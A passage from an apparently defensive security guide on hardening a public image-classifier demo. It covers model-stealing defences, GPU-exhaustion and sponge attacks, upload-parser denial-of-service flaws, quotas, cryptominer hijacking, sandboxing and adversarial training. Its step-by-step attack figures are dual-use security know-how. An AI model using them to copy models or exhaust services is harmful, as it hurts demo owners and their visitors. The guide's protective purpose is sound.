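Rounding the scores is the easiest defence, and honest visitors need only two decimal places, but it gives little protection. If the two-pixel classifier had reported 0.50, 0.05 and 0.98, the attacker would have calculated weights of −5.89 and 7.78 instead of −6 and 8. The copy would answer shark when the second pixel is more than 0.757 times as bright as the first, instead of 0.750. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on larger models, rounding to four or five places had no effect. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used labels alone.

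Returning only the top label is a stronger measure. It raised the average number of queries needed to copy a two-class model from 41 to about 2,050. For small neural networks, the researchers needed 108,200 queries to reach 99.2% agreement using labels alone, compared with 5,410 queries for 99.9% using scores. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared scores with labels found that scores produced better copies. But all the copies in the table of recent results were made from labels alone, so this defence makes copying slower and less exact but doesn't prevent it.

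Withholding the scores also hurts honest visitors more than rounding them does, because a low score is the only warning that the label may be wrong. In the running example, visitors would no longer see the target class's score climb as the picture changes, which is much of the point of the demo.

Showing only the top few classes, as Gradio's tutorial does, probably gives very little protection against copying. Jagielski and colleagues' copy of an ImageNet classifier was right 94.2% of the time when trained on the top five scores and 94.3% when trained on all 1,000.

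Some owners distort the scores to mislead a copier. *FlowGuard* (2026) points out that this doesn't prevent copying from the hard label, which must stay correct for the site to remain useful. Random variation in the answers has given mixed results. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) tested a type of network with built-in randomness. Compared with copies of an ordinary network, copies of this type agreed with the original less often on handwritten digits, about as often on clothing pictures, and slightly more often on CIFAR-10.

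A watermark is meant to help the owner prove that a copy came from their model. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to certain secret pictures, and a copy may learn to give the same answers. *DeepTracer* (2025) ties the watermark closely to the model's main task to try to make this more likely. Honest visitors should hardly notice the watermark, because they never send the secret pictures. But Thesia and Suthar note that watermarks don't prevent copying, and that copying often removes fragile ones. The owner also has to find the copy and be able to query it, which is impossible if a competitor uses it only in-house.

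None of these measures does much to prevent membership inference or inversion by someone who has a good copy of the model. Tramèr and colleagues discuss differential privacy, which limits how much any single picture can influence the model during training. This protects the training data but doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. They give the example of a model with every weight set to zero, which reveals nothing about anybody's data, though an attacker can copy it with only a few queries.

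### When there is little left to steal

None of these attacks threatens the running example, because its weights and training pictures are already public, so its owner can show all 1,000 scores to 16 decimal places without increasing the risk from these attacks.

An owner who retrains the network on public pictures and keeps the weights private risks only the model. One who trains on private pictures and publishes the weights has chosen to give the model away, but may not have considered that the weights can expose information about the pictures. In *LeakBoost*, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) used white-box access to probe a network's internal responses to a photograph, which made existing membership tests substantially better at identifying training pictures with few false positives. The attack runs on a downloaded copy of the model, so it works even if the demo is offline.

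## Using up a demo's computing power

Strangers can use up a demo's GPU time even if the demo holds nothing secret. A script can keep the GPU so busy that ordinary visitors give up waiting. If the owner pays for computing by the minute, the script can also run up a large bill. An intruder who can run commands on the server can take over the hardware, usually to mine cryptocurrency.

### What one request costs

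Suppose the GPU in the running example labels a picture in 10 milliseconds. Each step of an alteration takes about three times as much computation as labelling, because it also needs a gradient. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives about the same ratio. A 100-step request therefore takes 100 × 3 × 10 milliseconds, or 3 seconds, which is 300 times as long as labelling a picture.

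| Request | GPU time | Requests a minute that fill the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 10 milliseconds | 6,000 |
| Alteration, 20 steps | 0.6 seconds | 100 |
| Alteration, 100 steps | 3 seconds | 20 |
| Alteration, 1,000 steps | 30 seconds | 2 |
| Alteration, 1,000,000 steps | 8 hours 20 minutes | A single request |

One visitor who requests a 100-step alteration every three seconds uses all of the GPU's time. A limit of 60 requests a minute slows down some query attacks but wouldn't prevent this. Sixty label requests a minute use 1% of the GPU's time, while sixty alteration requests would need three GPUs. The owner should therefore count GPU seconds rather than requests.

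An attacker can spoil the demo without filling the GPU. If requests arrive at random times and each takes S seconds, queueing theory gives the average wait as

W = ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the time that the GPU is busy. Suppose ordinary visitors request ten alterations a minute, which keeps the GPU busy half the time. They wait 1.5 seconds on average. If a script adds eight requests a minute, the GPU is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 13.5 seconds. With one more request a minute, it is 28.5 seconds.

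### Queues, caps and quotas

A queue stops simultaneous requests from competing for the GPU's memory, but it doesn't make the GPU faster. If a script sends a 100-step request every two seconds, the wait reaches five minutes after ten minutes. The owner can limit the queue to 20 jobs so that nobody waits more than a minute. The server then rejects new requests when the queue is full, and the script will get most of the places that open up because it sends requests most often.

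Limiting each visitor to one waiting job helps more, because a script that uses one address can then delay everyone else by only about 3 seconds at a time. The server can also run labelling requests between the steps of an alteration. A labelling request then waits at most 30 milliseconds for the current step to finish, so labelling keeps working while somebody floods the site with alteration requests.

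A cap of 20 steps reduces the computation needed for an alteration by four fifths. The server can save more by stopping as soon as the network outputs the target class. This shortens honest requests, but an attacker can still make the server run all 20 steps by setting a distance limit so small that the label never changes.

A time limit also protects against causes of delay that the owner didn't foresee. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how long ordinary inputs take and returning an error for any input that takes much longer. In the running example, the code should check the clock between steps, because the GPU may keep running the job after the web page stops waiting for an answer.

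A daily quota of 60 GPU seconds would give each visitor enough time for either 20 alterations of 100 steps each or 6,000 labels. An attacker would have to pose as 60 visitors to keep the GPU busy for an hour, and as 1,440 to keep it busy for a day.

The gallery of fixed photographs suggested earlier would remove most of the problem. The owner could alter each of 30 photographs towards each of the 1,000 classes in advance, which would take 25 hours of GPU time. After that, the server would only send finished pictures.

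### Inputs that cost more than they appear to

Raising the step count is an obvious way to make a request use more computing power. Shumailov and colleagues studied a less obvious way, using inputs of ordinary size that take unusually long to process, which they called sponge examples. These worked best on language models, which split text into pieces called tokens before processing it. The word "Athazagoraphobia" has 16 letters and becomes four tokens. With one typing error it becomes seven, and a 16-character string with a slash after every letter becomes 16. A translation model also writes its answer one token at a time until it produces an end marker, so text that leads to a long translation takes even more computation.

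The researchers tested this on Microsoft's Azure translation service with only black-box access. They sent it a pool of texts, timed the responses and built new texts from the slowest ones. Texts of 50 characters raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The 6,000-fold increase is from the average time for ordinary texts to the time for the slowest text, and results varied a lot within the pool. The researchers paid for about 200,000 queries, ran them at night in the data centre's time zone and told Microsoft what they had found.

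Searches like this can take a very long time without access to the model. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that this is partly because the target answers more slowly as the attacker's inputs improve.

An ordinary image classifier such as ResNet-50 offers much less to exploit, because it performs the same operations on every upload. Only the number of units that output zero varies, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge picture makes fewer units output zero, so these chips save less energy. Shumailov and colleagues raised the share of non-zero outputs in ResNet-50 from 57% to 62%, which increased the energy use of a simulated chip of this kind by 2.6%.

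On GPUs, the difference was too small to observe reliably. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026; not the Gu and colleagues who studied hosting platforms) explains that ordinary GPU software generally doesn't skip zeros. It also cites a later study that found an increase of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that images with uniform surfaces have a similar effect to those found by searching, so an attacker can skip the search.

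If processing time rose in proportion to energy use, the most effective sponge picture would increase the time needed to label an image from 10 milliseconds to about 10.3. The owner of the demo in the running example can ignore sponge pictures and concentrate on the step slider.

### Vision models whose cost depends on the picture

Replacing ResNet-50 with a more elaborate model may expose a demo to more attacks. Some networks save time with early exits, which means they make a prediction after some of their layers and skip the rest if confidence is high enough. An attacker can alter a picture so that every early prediction is uncertain and the network has to run every layer. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a test of one such attack, DeepSloth, on a network split between a small device and a cloud server. The attack sent 96% of CIFAR-10 pictures on to the cloud and raised the average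 response time from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds.

Such an attack mostly cancels the savings from running only part of the network, so an owner with enough capacity to run the whole network on every picture should be fairly safe. The same goes for vision transformers that save computation by dropping the unimportant parts of a picture. The DeSparsify attack made them keep every part, which raised their workload by 44% to 100% without changing the label.

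Object detectors draw boxes around the things in a picture. They first propose many overlapping boxes, then compare them to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes. An attack called Groundswell raised the number of proposed boxes from 101 to about 19,000, but total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector also missed most of the real objects, which the demo's owner might notice.

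An independent evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues casts doubt on how practical these attacks are. They tested four attacks on 15 detectors from the YOLO family and found that an attack made for one version or size did not work on another. They also concluded that if a GPU does the comparisons, an attacker can't produce enough boxes to delay the answer by even a tenth of a second. They based this on timing artificial sets of boxes, not on running every attack on every machine. On an ordinary processor, the older YOLOv5 could take 2 seconds because it passes on up to 25,000 boxes, while YOLOv8, which passes on at most 8,000, stayed under half a second.

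YOLO software also has a setting for the maximum number of boxes in the result, but lowering it doesn't speed up the comparisons, because the software applies the limit afterwards. An owner has to limit the amount of work sent to a compute-heavy stage, not just the number of results it returns. In the running example, showing three labels instead of 1,000 saves almost no GPU time, whereas capping the number of steps saves a lot.

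Vision-language models, which describe a picture in sentences, have the same weakness as the translator. An attack called Verbose Images made four of them produce answers about eight times as long as usual, which took between 2 and 24 times as long to generate, depending on the model. With black-box access, VLMInferSlow increased the response time by up to 115%. According to *ChronoPatch* (2026), which describes a newer black-box attack on these models, VLMInferSlow needs the model's raw outputs for each token as well as the text, so a demo that shows only the text would not give it enough information.

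A maximum answer length limits the damage. If captions are normally 20 tokens long and the server stops at 40, an attacker can at most double their length. Many owners leave the limit at a high default. In one count of public translation models on Hugging Face, 1,370 of 1,455 had a limit between 500 and 600 tokens.

Combining models can multiply the computation required. If a detector finds the objects in a photograph and a classifier labels each one, a picture that makes the detector report hundreds of objects creates hundreds of jobs for the classifier. An attack called AESOP, which targets such combinations, increased the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of 2,407, compared with 117 for the best attack on a single model in the same system. In a more realistic test that limited how much data could wait between models, the system either slowed down about a hundredfold or discarded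 96.7% of its data.

### Stalling Gradio before the picture reaches the GPU

An attacker can also stop the server at the upload stage, before any model runs. Gradio and the frameworks it builds on use one thread, called the event loop, to manage many connections. If an upload keeps that thread busy, the server can't respond to anyone else.

Browsers send an uploaded file as part of a form, with a marker called a boundary between the parts. The Python library python-multipart separates these parts. OSV's *CVE-2024-53981* (2024) describes how the library skipped surplus bytes around the boundaries one at a time and wrote a log entry for each. A request with a long run of such bytes could stall the whole server. Version 0.0.18 fixed this. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1410* (2026) reports a similar stall in Gradio's upload process, caused by extra characters at the end of a boundary. The last affected version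 it lists is 5.22.0.

A very long file name can also make Gradio unresponsive, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-0187* (2025). The entry rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity because anyone can exploit it without logging in, even though it exposes no data. Snyk's *gradio@5.25.0 vulnerabilities* still listed no fixed version in April 2025.

More flaws of this kind appeared in 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-pp6c-gr5w-3c5g*, python-multipart set no limit on the number or size of the headers that describe each part of a form, so a single request could use a lot of processor time. Version 0.0.27 fixed this, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42561* (2026). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1941* (2026) describes a flaw in Starlette, one of the frameworks under Gradio: a server that received an ordinary large file accepted no new connections while it moved the file from memory to disk.

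A quota of GPU seconds does not stop these requests, because they never use the GPU. It also does not stop decompression bombs, which exhaust the server's memory when it decodes the image. The owner has to keep python-multipart and Starlette, as well as Gradio, up to date and refuse oversized requests before Python starts to read them.

### How Hugging Face rations free GPUs

Hugging Face lends GPUs to demos through ZeroGPU. A demo gets a GPU when a visitor calls a function that needs one, and gives it back when the function ends. Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU* lists a daily quota for each type of visitor. The last column shows how many 3-second alterations each quota would cover if the running example took the same time on Hugging Face's hardware.

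| Visitor | GPU time a day | Priority in the queue | 100-step alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not logged in | 2 minutes | Low | 40 |
| Free account | 5 minutes | Medium | 100 |
| PRO subscriber or Team member | 40 minutes | Highest | 800 |
| Enterprise member | 60 minutes | Highest | 1,200 |

The quota resets 24 hours after the visitor's first use. Visitors who have used more of it move down the queue, so heavy users face longer waits before they run out. By default, the visitor gets half of an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU. A demo can be set to use a whole one, which uses up the quota twice as fast.

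ZeroGPU also limits the length of each call, to 60 seconds by default. The developer can set a different limit or have the demo calculate it from the visitor's inputs, such as the number of steps. The system rejects a call if its limit is longer than the visitor's remaining quota. A user in the forum post *Issue with ZeroGPU Quota on Hugging Face Pro Account* quotes the error message "90s requested vs. 14s left". If the owner of the running example kept the default, a visitor without an account could make only about 21 alterations, because less than 60 seconds would then be left. With a limit of 3 seconds, the visitor could make all 40. The code that calculates the limit must also apply the cap on steps, or a visitor could reserve far more time than the demo should use.

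ZeroGPU's quotas belong to the visitors, so a busy or abusive visitor uses up their own allowance and the demo's owner gets no bill. Hugging Face's *ZeroGPU overquota* (2026) announced on 10 April that PRO subscribers can buy extra time. They pay in advance, so they can't run up a debt.

The quota system depends on recognising visitors. *ZeroGPU quota shows 0s left despite active Pro subscription*, another forum thread, explains that a request without a user's identity token may count as anonymous, with a quota tied to the IP address. This probably happened to the user with 14 seconds left. They were paying for a subscription, but the error message advised them to create a free account to get more time.

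### Telling visitors apart

Without accounts, an owner usually has to set quotas by internet address. Addresses are scarce, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one. With a quota of 60 GPU seconds per address, a class of 30 students on one school connection would get 2 seconds each, which isn't enough for one alteration. A thousand mobile network customers sharing one address would get six labels each.

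Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied IP addresses shared by many users at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. They found that sites restricted the request rate of shared addresses three times as often as that of other addresses. Bots accounted for a smaller share of the requests from shared addresses, on average 7% compared with 13.1% for the others. But shared addresses send more requests in total, about 16 times as many according to slides by Giotsas (2025). They are most common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, so limits by address most affect people in poorer countries.

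Limits on requests per IP address do little against an attacker who rents many addresses. They are still worth having against a single careless script, as long as the owner sets them high enough for a classroom of students sharing one address.

Requiring a login lets the owner count requests per account, which works better as long as accounts take some effort to get. Hugging Face requires a verified email address and an account at least 30 days old before it lets people host ZeroGPU demos for free. A similar rule for visitors would stop an attacker from using accounts created on the day of an attack, but it would also turn away nearly everyone who just wanted to try the demo. The owner in the running example could keep labelling open to everyone and require a login only for alterations, but would then have accounts to protect.

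Proof of work doesn't require identifying visitors. Before the server accepts a job, the visitor's browser must solve a puzzle, typically finding a number whose hash starts with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ tries on average, while checking the answer takes one. If k is 20, the browser needs about a million tries. A laptop that makes 500,000 tries a second needs about 2 seconds, and an old phone might need 20. An attacker with a GPU can make over a billion tries a second and would need about a millisecond. Proof of work therefore deters simple scripts, but it delays visitors with cheap phones the most, and they are often the same people hurt by address-based limits.

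### Bills and spending caps

A server rented at a fixed monthly price costs no more during an attack, but a service that automatically starts more GPUs when the queue grows can run up a large bill. If a script sent ten 100-step requests a second, which an ordinary laptop can do, the host would need 30 GPUs to keep up. At Hugging Face's price for extra ZeroGPU time, which works out to $6 an hour per GPU, the owner would pay $180 an hour, or $4,320 a day.

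A spending cap limits the loss by shutting the demo down once it has used up a set amount. A cap of $20 a day pays for 4,000 alterations, far more than a small demo is likely to need. With only an email warning, the bill would reach $1,440 if the owner slept through eight hours of abuse.

The cap also gives an attacker a way to take the site offline. At $180 an hour, the script would use up the day's $20 in less than seven minutes, and the demo would stay down until the next day. An hourly cap of 83 cents costs no more per day and lets the site come back every hour. A simpler choice for a hobby demo is to limit it to one GPU. The site then slows down during an attack, but the owner knows the maximum cost.

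### Hijacked GPU servers

These limits don't affect an intruder who runs their own programs on the server, because those programs bypass the demo's queue. In March 2026, the security company Censys found a campaign against ComfyUI, an image-generation program that people often run on rented GPU machines. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) explains that users can extend ComfyUI with add-ons called custom nodes, some of which run any Python code typed into them. Strangers can use these nodes too if the server is open to the internet without a login. If a server had no suitable node, the attackers' software tried to install one.

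Censys found more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers exposed to the internet. The attackers' log of one scan, covering about 6,400 addresses, lists 624 ComfyUI servers, 214 of them vulnerable, and 97 successful break-ins. Some of the 97 may have been decoys set up by researchers, since the attackers ran into many of those. The attackers' software repeated its scan every three to four hours, so a server could be hijacked within hours of going online.

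The hijacked machines mined the cryptocurrencies Monero and Conflux and relayed other people's internet traffic. Such relays are one source of the addresses that attackers use to get around limits. An April version of the malware also reserved each Nvidia GPU for a single program, so once the miner was running, the owner's image generator could no longer use the GPU. The malware also removed rival miners. Because it had several ways to restart after someone deleted it, rebuilding the server is better than cleaning it.

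Besides mining, attackers have used hijacked AI servers to flood other sites with traffic, according to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. Akamai says these servers attract attackers because they have so much computing power and bandwidth.

The running example doesn't run code from visitors, so an intruder would first have to exploit a flaw in the framework or the decoder. The owner can watch for a miner by comparing the work recorded in the demo's queue with the time the GPU was busy. If the queue recorded 40 minutes of work yesterday and the GPU was busy for 24 hours, something else is using the GPU. The GPU figure should come from the hosting company's graphs if possible, because the malware in the ComfyUI campaign hid its processes from the usual tools on the server.

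## Hardening a demo, layer by layer

A site without a GPU or an upload page has very little for an intruder to hijack, so the owner of the running example should work out how much of it needs a server before adding defences.

### Removing what strangers can attack

A demo that runs in the visitor's browser needs only a host for fixed files, but it requires a large download and makes the weights public. A gallery of finished pictures works on any phone, but visitors can't try their own photographs, which for some demos is the whole attraction. The 30 photographs and 1,000 target classes suggested earlier make 30,000 altered pictures, or 3 gigabytes at about 100 kilobytes each. The owner should save them as PNGs, because JPEG compression could undo some of the alterations.

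An owner who keeps accepting uploads can still drop features. Vercel did this in August 2026 because a crafted AVIF picture could let strangers run commands on servers using its web framework, Next.js. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* that the corrected versions pass AVIF pictures on unchanged. The server no longer decodes them, but visitors may have to download larger files.

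Many demos are built for a single conference or course, and the safest thing to do afterwards is to take them down. A demo opened in June 2024 and then forgotten would still run a version of Gradio from before the Trail of Bits audit. On launch day, the owner can schedule a date to shut the demo down and replace it with a static page showing a few recorded results, so that links in papers still work. The owner should also revoke any access keys and remove the DNS record that points the demo's domain name to the old server. If that record stays, the next customer to rent the server's address could publish pages under the demo's name.

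### Splitting the server

Suppose the owner decides to keep both uploads and alterations. In the simplest version of the site, one Python program receives the file, decodes it, runs the network and holds whatever keys the owner gave it, so a flaw in any part exposes all the others. The hardened site divides the work among separate processes:

- The front end runs Gradio. It receives the upload, shows the results and holds no secrets.
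- The decoder worker opens one file, shrinks and crops the picture, passes on the pixels and exits. It has no network access.
- The model process holds the weights and uses the GPU. It accepts pixels, a class number and a few settings such as the step count, and never opens an uploaded file.

The worker always returns 150,528 bytes, one for each colour value. The front end reads exactly that many and treats any other length as an error. The output has no header to interpret, and every byte sequence of that length is a valid picture. An intruder who takes over the worker can therefore send the network any picture they like, but they could already do that by uploading it.

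The owner should have the worker and the front end exchange plain bytes rather than pickle, the format Python processes usually use to exchange data. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, so if the front end loaded one from a hijacked worker, the intruder could run commands on the front end too.

The model process should check the class number and the other settings again, because an intruder may control the front end. It should also enforce the time limit on each job. After altering a picture, it rounds the result to whole brightness steps and returns another 150,528 bytes, which the front end converts to a new PNG.

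Each worker handles a single upload, so its memory never contains another visitor's photograph. Its environment also contains no secrets, so a flaw that leaks its memory reveals little except the attacker's own picture. An intruder also can't wait in the worker for the next visitor.

The owner has to start each worker as a new program rather than as a copy of a running one. For years, copying was Python's default on Linux. A copy inherits its parent's memory, including any secrets, and uses the same memory addresses, so an attacker could use addresses leaked by one copy to attack the next.

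Starting Python and Pillow might take a third of a second, but the front end can hide this delay by keeping two idle workers ready. With Pillow's pixel limit set as suggested earlier, limits of 400 MB of memory and five seconds of processor time per worker should be plenty. Four workers then use at most 1.6 GB in total, and a decompression bomb stops only the worker processing it.

If the front end and the model run in separate containers, a Gradio flaw that lets visitors read any file exposes the front end's code and perhaps some recent uploads, but not the weights. An intruder in the front end can still watch uploads arrive and show visitors false labels.

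Discourse, the forum software through which Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code, added a sandbox for image processing two days after that attack. rootxharsh and colleagues describe it as an extra layer on top of the libheif fix. Discourse's developers already had much of what they needed, because Saffron and Jarvis (2026) had released *Safe Image*, a library for handling untrusted pictures, in June. The July sandbox may have used it. In July, however, the forum still passed HEIF uploads straight to ImageMagick without that protection.

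The guide to Discourse's *Safe Image* library describes a worker much like the one above. The worker has no network access and can reach only the files needed for the current job, some system libraries and temporary folders. If the sandbox fails to start, the job fails. The guide also describes what the library does without a sandbox, such as refusing risky formats, but cautions that "policy alone is not a sandbox".

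An early version could run the image library libvips inside the main program. A later version, *Safe Image*, moves all libvips work to a separate helper. The main program still reads the dimensions of SVG drawings, so a flaw in that code would bypass the sandbox. The running example avoids this risk by refusing SVG.

### Containers, filters and virtual machines

All ordinary programs on a computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages files, memory and devices. Programs use system calls to ask the kernel to do things such as open a file or connect to another machine. An intruder in the worker can make system calls too, so a sandbox has to limit which calls the worker can make and what those calls can reach.

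A container gives a program its own view of the disk, the network and other programs. Its system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let an intruder escape to the host. Running the whole demo in one container protects the host, but it doesn't separate the programs inside, so it doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the image decoder from reaching the model's weights.

Linux has a system-call filter named seccomp. The digital-sign service info-beamer uses seccomp's strictest mode when reading customers' uploads, according to its *Safe file format probing and thumbnail extraction*. In this mode, a program can read and write files that are already open, and exit, but do almost nothing else. It can't request more memory, so it has to reserve enough beforehand. Pillow allocates memory as it works, so the running example needs a looser filter that allows memory requests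 but blocks network connections and the starting of other programs.

Landlock, another Linux feature, restricts which files a program can reach. It was first proposed in March 2016 and added to Linux in April 2021, with version 5.13 (Landlock, 2025). A program can apply Landlock to itself without administrator rights, which suits an owner who rents space on a platform and can't configure the host. A Landlock workshop (2024) sandboxed an old version of ImageMagick with known flaws to show how this limits the damage they can do. Landlock also works well with seccomp. The Ruby Toolbox describes a helper that starts the image program under Landlock rules, memory and time limits, and an optional seccomp filter that blocks network access.

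Stronger isolation keeps the worker away from most of the host's kernel. Google's gVisor intercepts system calls and handles most of them in its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program. A small virtual machine has its own complete kernel and shares the hardware through a hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. Amazon's Firecracker can start such a machine in about an eighth of a second.

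| Isolation | What the worker still shares | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Kernel, disk and network | Almost none |
| Container | The host's kernel | Some setup |
| Container with seccomp and Landlock | The parts of the kernel it is allowed to use | An update may need a blocked call |
| gVisor | A much smaller part of the kernel | Slower system calls |
| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | More memory, slower start |
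| Separate computer | The network connection | A second server |

Decoding a picture involves a lot of arithmetic and few system calls, so gVisor should slow the worker very little.

The GPU is harder to isolate because every container that uses it sends commands through its driver, a large piece of software that runs in the host's kernel. gVisor forwards a limited set of GPU calls to the same driver, so a flaw there could still let an intruder escape the sandbox. A virtual machine can have a whole GPU and run the driver in its own kernel, but then programs outside it can't easily share the card. The software that connects containers to GPUs can also have flaws. In 2025, the security company Wiz found one in Nvidia's container toolkit that let a malicious container take over its host.

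The decoder in the hardened site doesn't need the GPU, so the site's owner can run it in gVisor or a virtual machine without having to provide GPU access there. The model process can still reach the GPU driver, but it receives only pixels and a few checked numbers. An attacker who takes over the front end must still find a flaw in the model process before they can send their own commands to the driver.

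### Outgoing traffic and credentials

The hardened site almost never needs to open a connection to another server, because its weights are already in the container and the front end only answers visitors. A firewall that blocks new outgoing connections stops SSRF, keeps a cryptocurrency miner from reaching its mining pool, and prevents an intruder from downloading more tools. It should also block DNS lookups, since an intruder can hide stolen data in the names being looked up. The rules have to be set outside the container so that an intruder inside it can't change them.

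Data can still leave in the demo's replies. Owners on shared platforms such as Hugging Face may also be unable to set such a rule.

On a rented machine, the owner should take particular care with the metadata service, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer at the internal address 169.254.169.254. Amazon's newer version requires the caller to get a token first, and Amazon advises customers to disable the older one. Google and Microsoft require a special header in each request. These measures stop most SSRF attacks, because the attacker usually controls only the address the server fetches, but they don't stop an intruder who can run commands. The owner should also block the address and give the machine no cloud permissions, so that the service has no credentials to return.

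If the demo has to accept links to pictures, a separate process should download them. *Safe Image* permits only the standard web ports, refuses private addresses, limits redirects and connects to the same IP address that it checked. This avoids both mistakes in MLflow's filter. The downloader can't run in the decoder's sandbox because it needs a network connection, but it never decodes a picture.

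Some demos need keys, for instance to download private weights. A Hugging Face token can be limited to reading one repository, and the owner can use it only while building the container, so that the running site never has it. The owner should check that the finished container doesn't contain a copy. A key for sending logs should permit adding entries but not reading or deleting them. These narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, though they leave the owner with more keys to renew.

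### Visitors' files and the logs

Browsers keep websites apart by domain, so a script in an uploaded file can't read the main site's login cookies if the file is served from a separate domain. This would have limited the damage from the script uploads that Trail of Bits found in Gradio.

Discourse had a similar flaw that affected sites with separate storage for uploads. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66488* (2026), the scripts ran only on the storage domain, without the site's credentials, and the flaw scored 4.6 out of 10 for severity. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for web developers, recommends keeping uploads on a separate server where possible.

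The running example can avoid most of the problem by never sending an upload back. It makes a new PNG from the pixels, so the original file's scripts, hidden text and metadata don't survive. Pillow's maintainers warn that published pictures can carry over GPS coordinates, which may show where a visitor lives. The owner also has to keep Gradio's file route from serving the original.

The site should delete uploads as soon as it has finished with them. The worker can keep its temporary files in memory, so they vanish when it exits. Pillow's maintainers recommend in-memory storage for temporary folders because an error can leave files behind on an ordinary disk. Gradio keeps its own copies, but it can be set to delete them after a chosen time. Ten minutes is enough for a visitor to download a result. The owner should also exclude these folders from backups, or a deleted photograph may survive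 in a backup for months.

The logs have to outlive the pictures if they are to help with an investigation. For each request, the owner can record:

- the time, a random request number and the visitor's internet address;
- the file's size, format, dimensions and keyed hash;
- the target class, step count and GPU seconds used;
- whether the worker finished, ran out of memory or crashed.

At 300 bytes a request, logging 10,000 requests a day produces 90 megabytes of logs in 30 days. After that, the owner can delete the oldest entries automatically. A separate machine should hold the logs so that an intruder can't erase them.

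Pillow's maintainers suggest logging either the file name or a hash. The hash is better because a file name may contain someone's name. It should be a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret stored elsewhere. As with Blacklight's fingerprints, a thief then needs both the log and the secret to check whether a known photograph was uploaded. The owner can change the secret every month and delete the old secret along with the logs that used it.

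Crashes should trigger an alert. Hacktron's researchers repeatedly crashed the image software on the sites they tested by uploading thousands of pictures, yet Cornelißen reports that, as far as the team knows, only Shopify noticed. In the running example, crashes should be rare enough that five in an hour are worth investigating. The owner can't reproduce a crash without the picture that caused it, which makes it difficult to investigate. They could save each file that crashes the worker, encrypted and out of the site's reach, delete it after a week, and tell visitors about this on the upload page. A few of the saved files will be innocent photographs.

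### Rebuilding when a dependency changes

A container keeps the libraries it had when the owner built it. Cornelißen points out that libheif didn't appear in Discourse's own list of dependencies, so a scanner that read only that list would have missed it. The owner should scan the finished container instead.

An Ubuntu container with libheif needed frequent updates in summer 2026. Security notices about the library came out on 18 June (OSV, *USN-8454-1*, 2026), 29 June (Ubuntu, *USN-8479-1*, 2026), 9 July (Ubuntu, *USN-8526-1*, 2026), 19 August (Ubuntu, *USN-8649-1*, 2026) and a week later (Ubuntu, *USN-8683-1*, 2026). The last notice included a flaw from the 19 August notice, this time for three older versions of Ubuntu.

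An owner who rebuilt on the first of each month could have been missing a published fix on 49 of the 75 days from 18 June to 1 September. Rebuilding nightly would have cut this to about five days.

Nightly rebuilding would not have protected Discourse, however. Cornelißen dates the public record of the libheif flaw to 19 May. The attack came on 25 July, but Debian didn't release a corrected package until 8 August. A rebuild installs only what the supplier has released, so an owner still needs the sandbox and sometimes has to remove a format until a fix arrives.

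Automatic rebuilding can also bring unwanted changes. In the forum post *Jumping from 2026.1 ESR to 2026.7*, a Discourse site owner explains that rebuilding with the common "stable" setting would have brought six months of new features along with the HEIF fix. Choosing a specific release series avoided this. Gradio demo owners have less choice, because several of the fixes described earlier came only in new 6.x versions. They can accept 6.x updates automatically but hold back version 7 until they have tried it.

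Before a new container goes live, an automatic test can upload a photo of a goldfish, check its label and alter the image towards one other class. The test should also upload a file in a forbidden format, try to connect from the worker to an outside server, and confirm that both attempts are blocked. This would catch a library update that needs a system call the filter blocks, or one that disables the sandbox without warning. If any check fails, the old version stays online and the owner gets a message.

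### Adversarial training

None of these layers makes the network harder to fool. Adversarial training does, by showing the network altered pictures while it learns. For each training picture x with the correct label y, the training program first looks for the change δ, within a limit ε, that raises the loss L the most. It then adjusts the weights w to reduce that loss:

min over w of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

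If the search for δ takes three steps, training needs about four times as much computation as usual. The finished network runs at normal speed. Researchers have published robust ImageNet networks that anyone can download.

Adversarial training reduces misclassification but does not eliminate it. Researchers measure a model's resistance by its robust accuracy, the share of pictures it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one. The figures below for robust models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. In these tests, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps, and any wrong label counts as a success.

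| Network | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 81% | Close to 0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (2020) | 64% | 35% |
| Best large networks (2024) | About 79% | About 60% |

Even the best of these networks lose nearly a quarter of their correct answers under attack. A robust ResNet-50 also gets 36 of 100 ordinary photographs wrong, compared with 19 for the usual version, so the protection makes results less accurate for honest visitors. The large networks avoid most of that loss in ordinary accuracy, but they use far more GPU time per request.

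The limit of 4 steps is about a third of the 0.05 limit used in many of the query attacks described earlier, and robust accuracy falls as the limit rises. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label would succeed less often than one who accepts any wrong label. These networks offer no guarantee against someone who crops a photograph or pastes a border around it.

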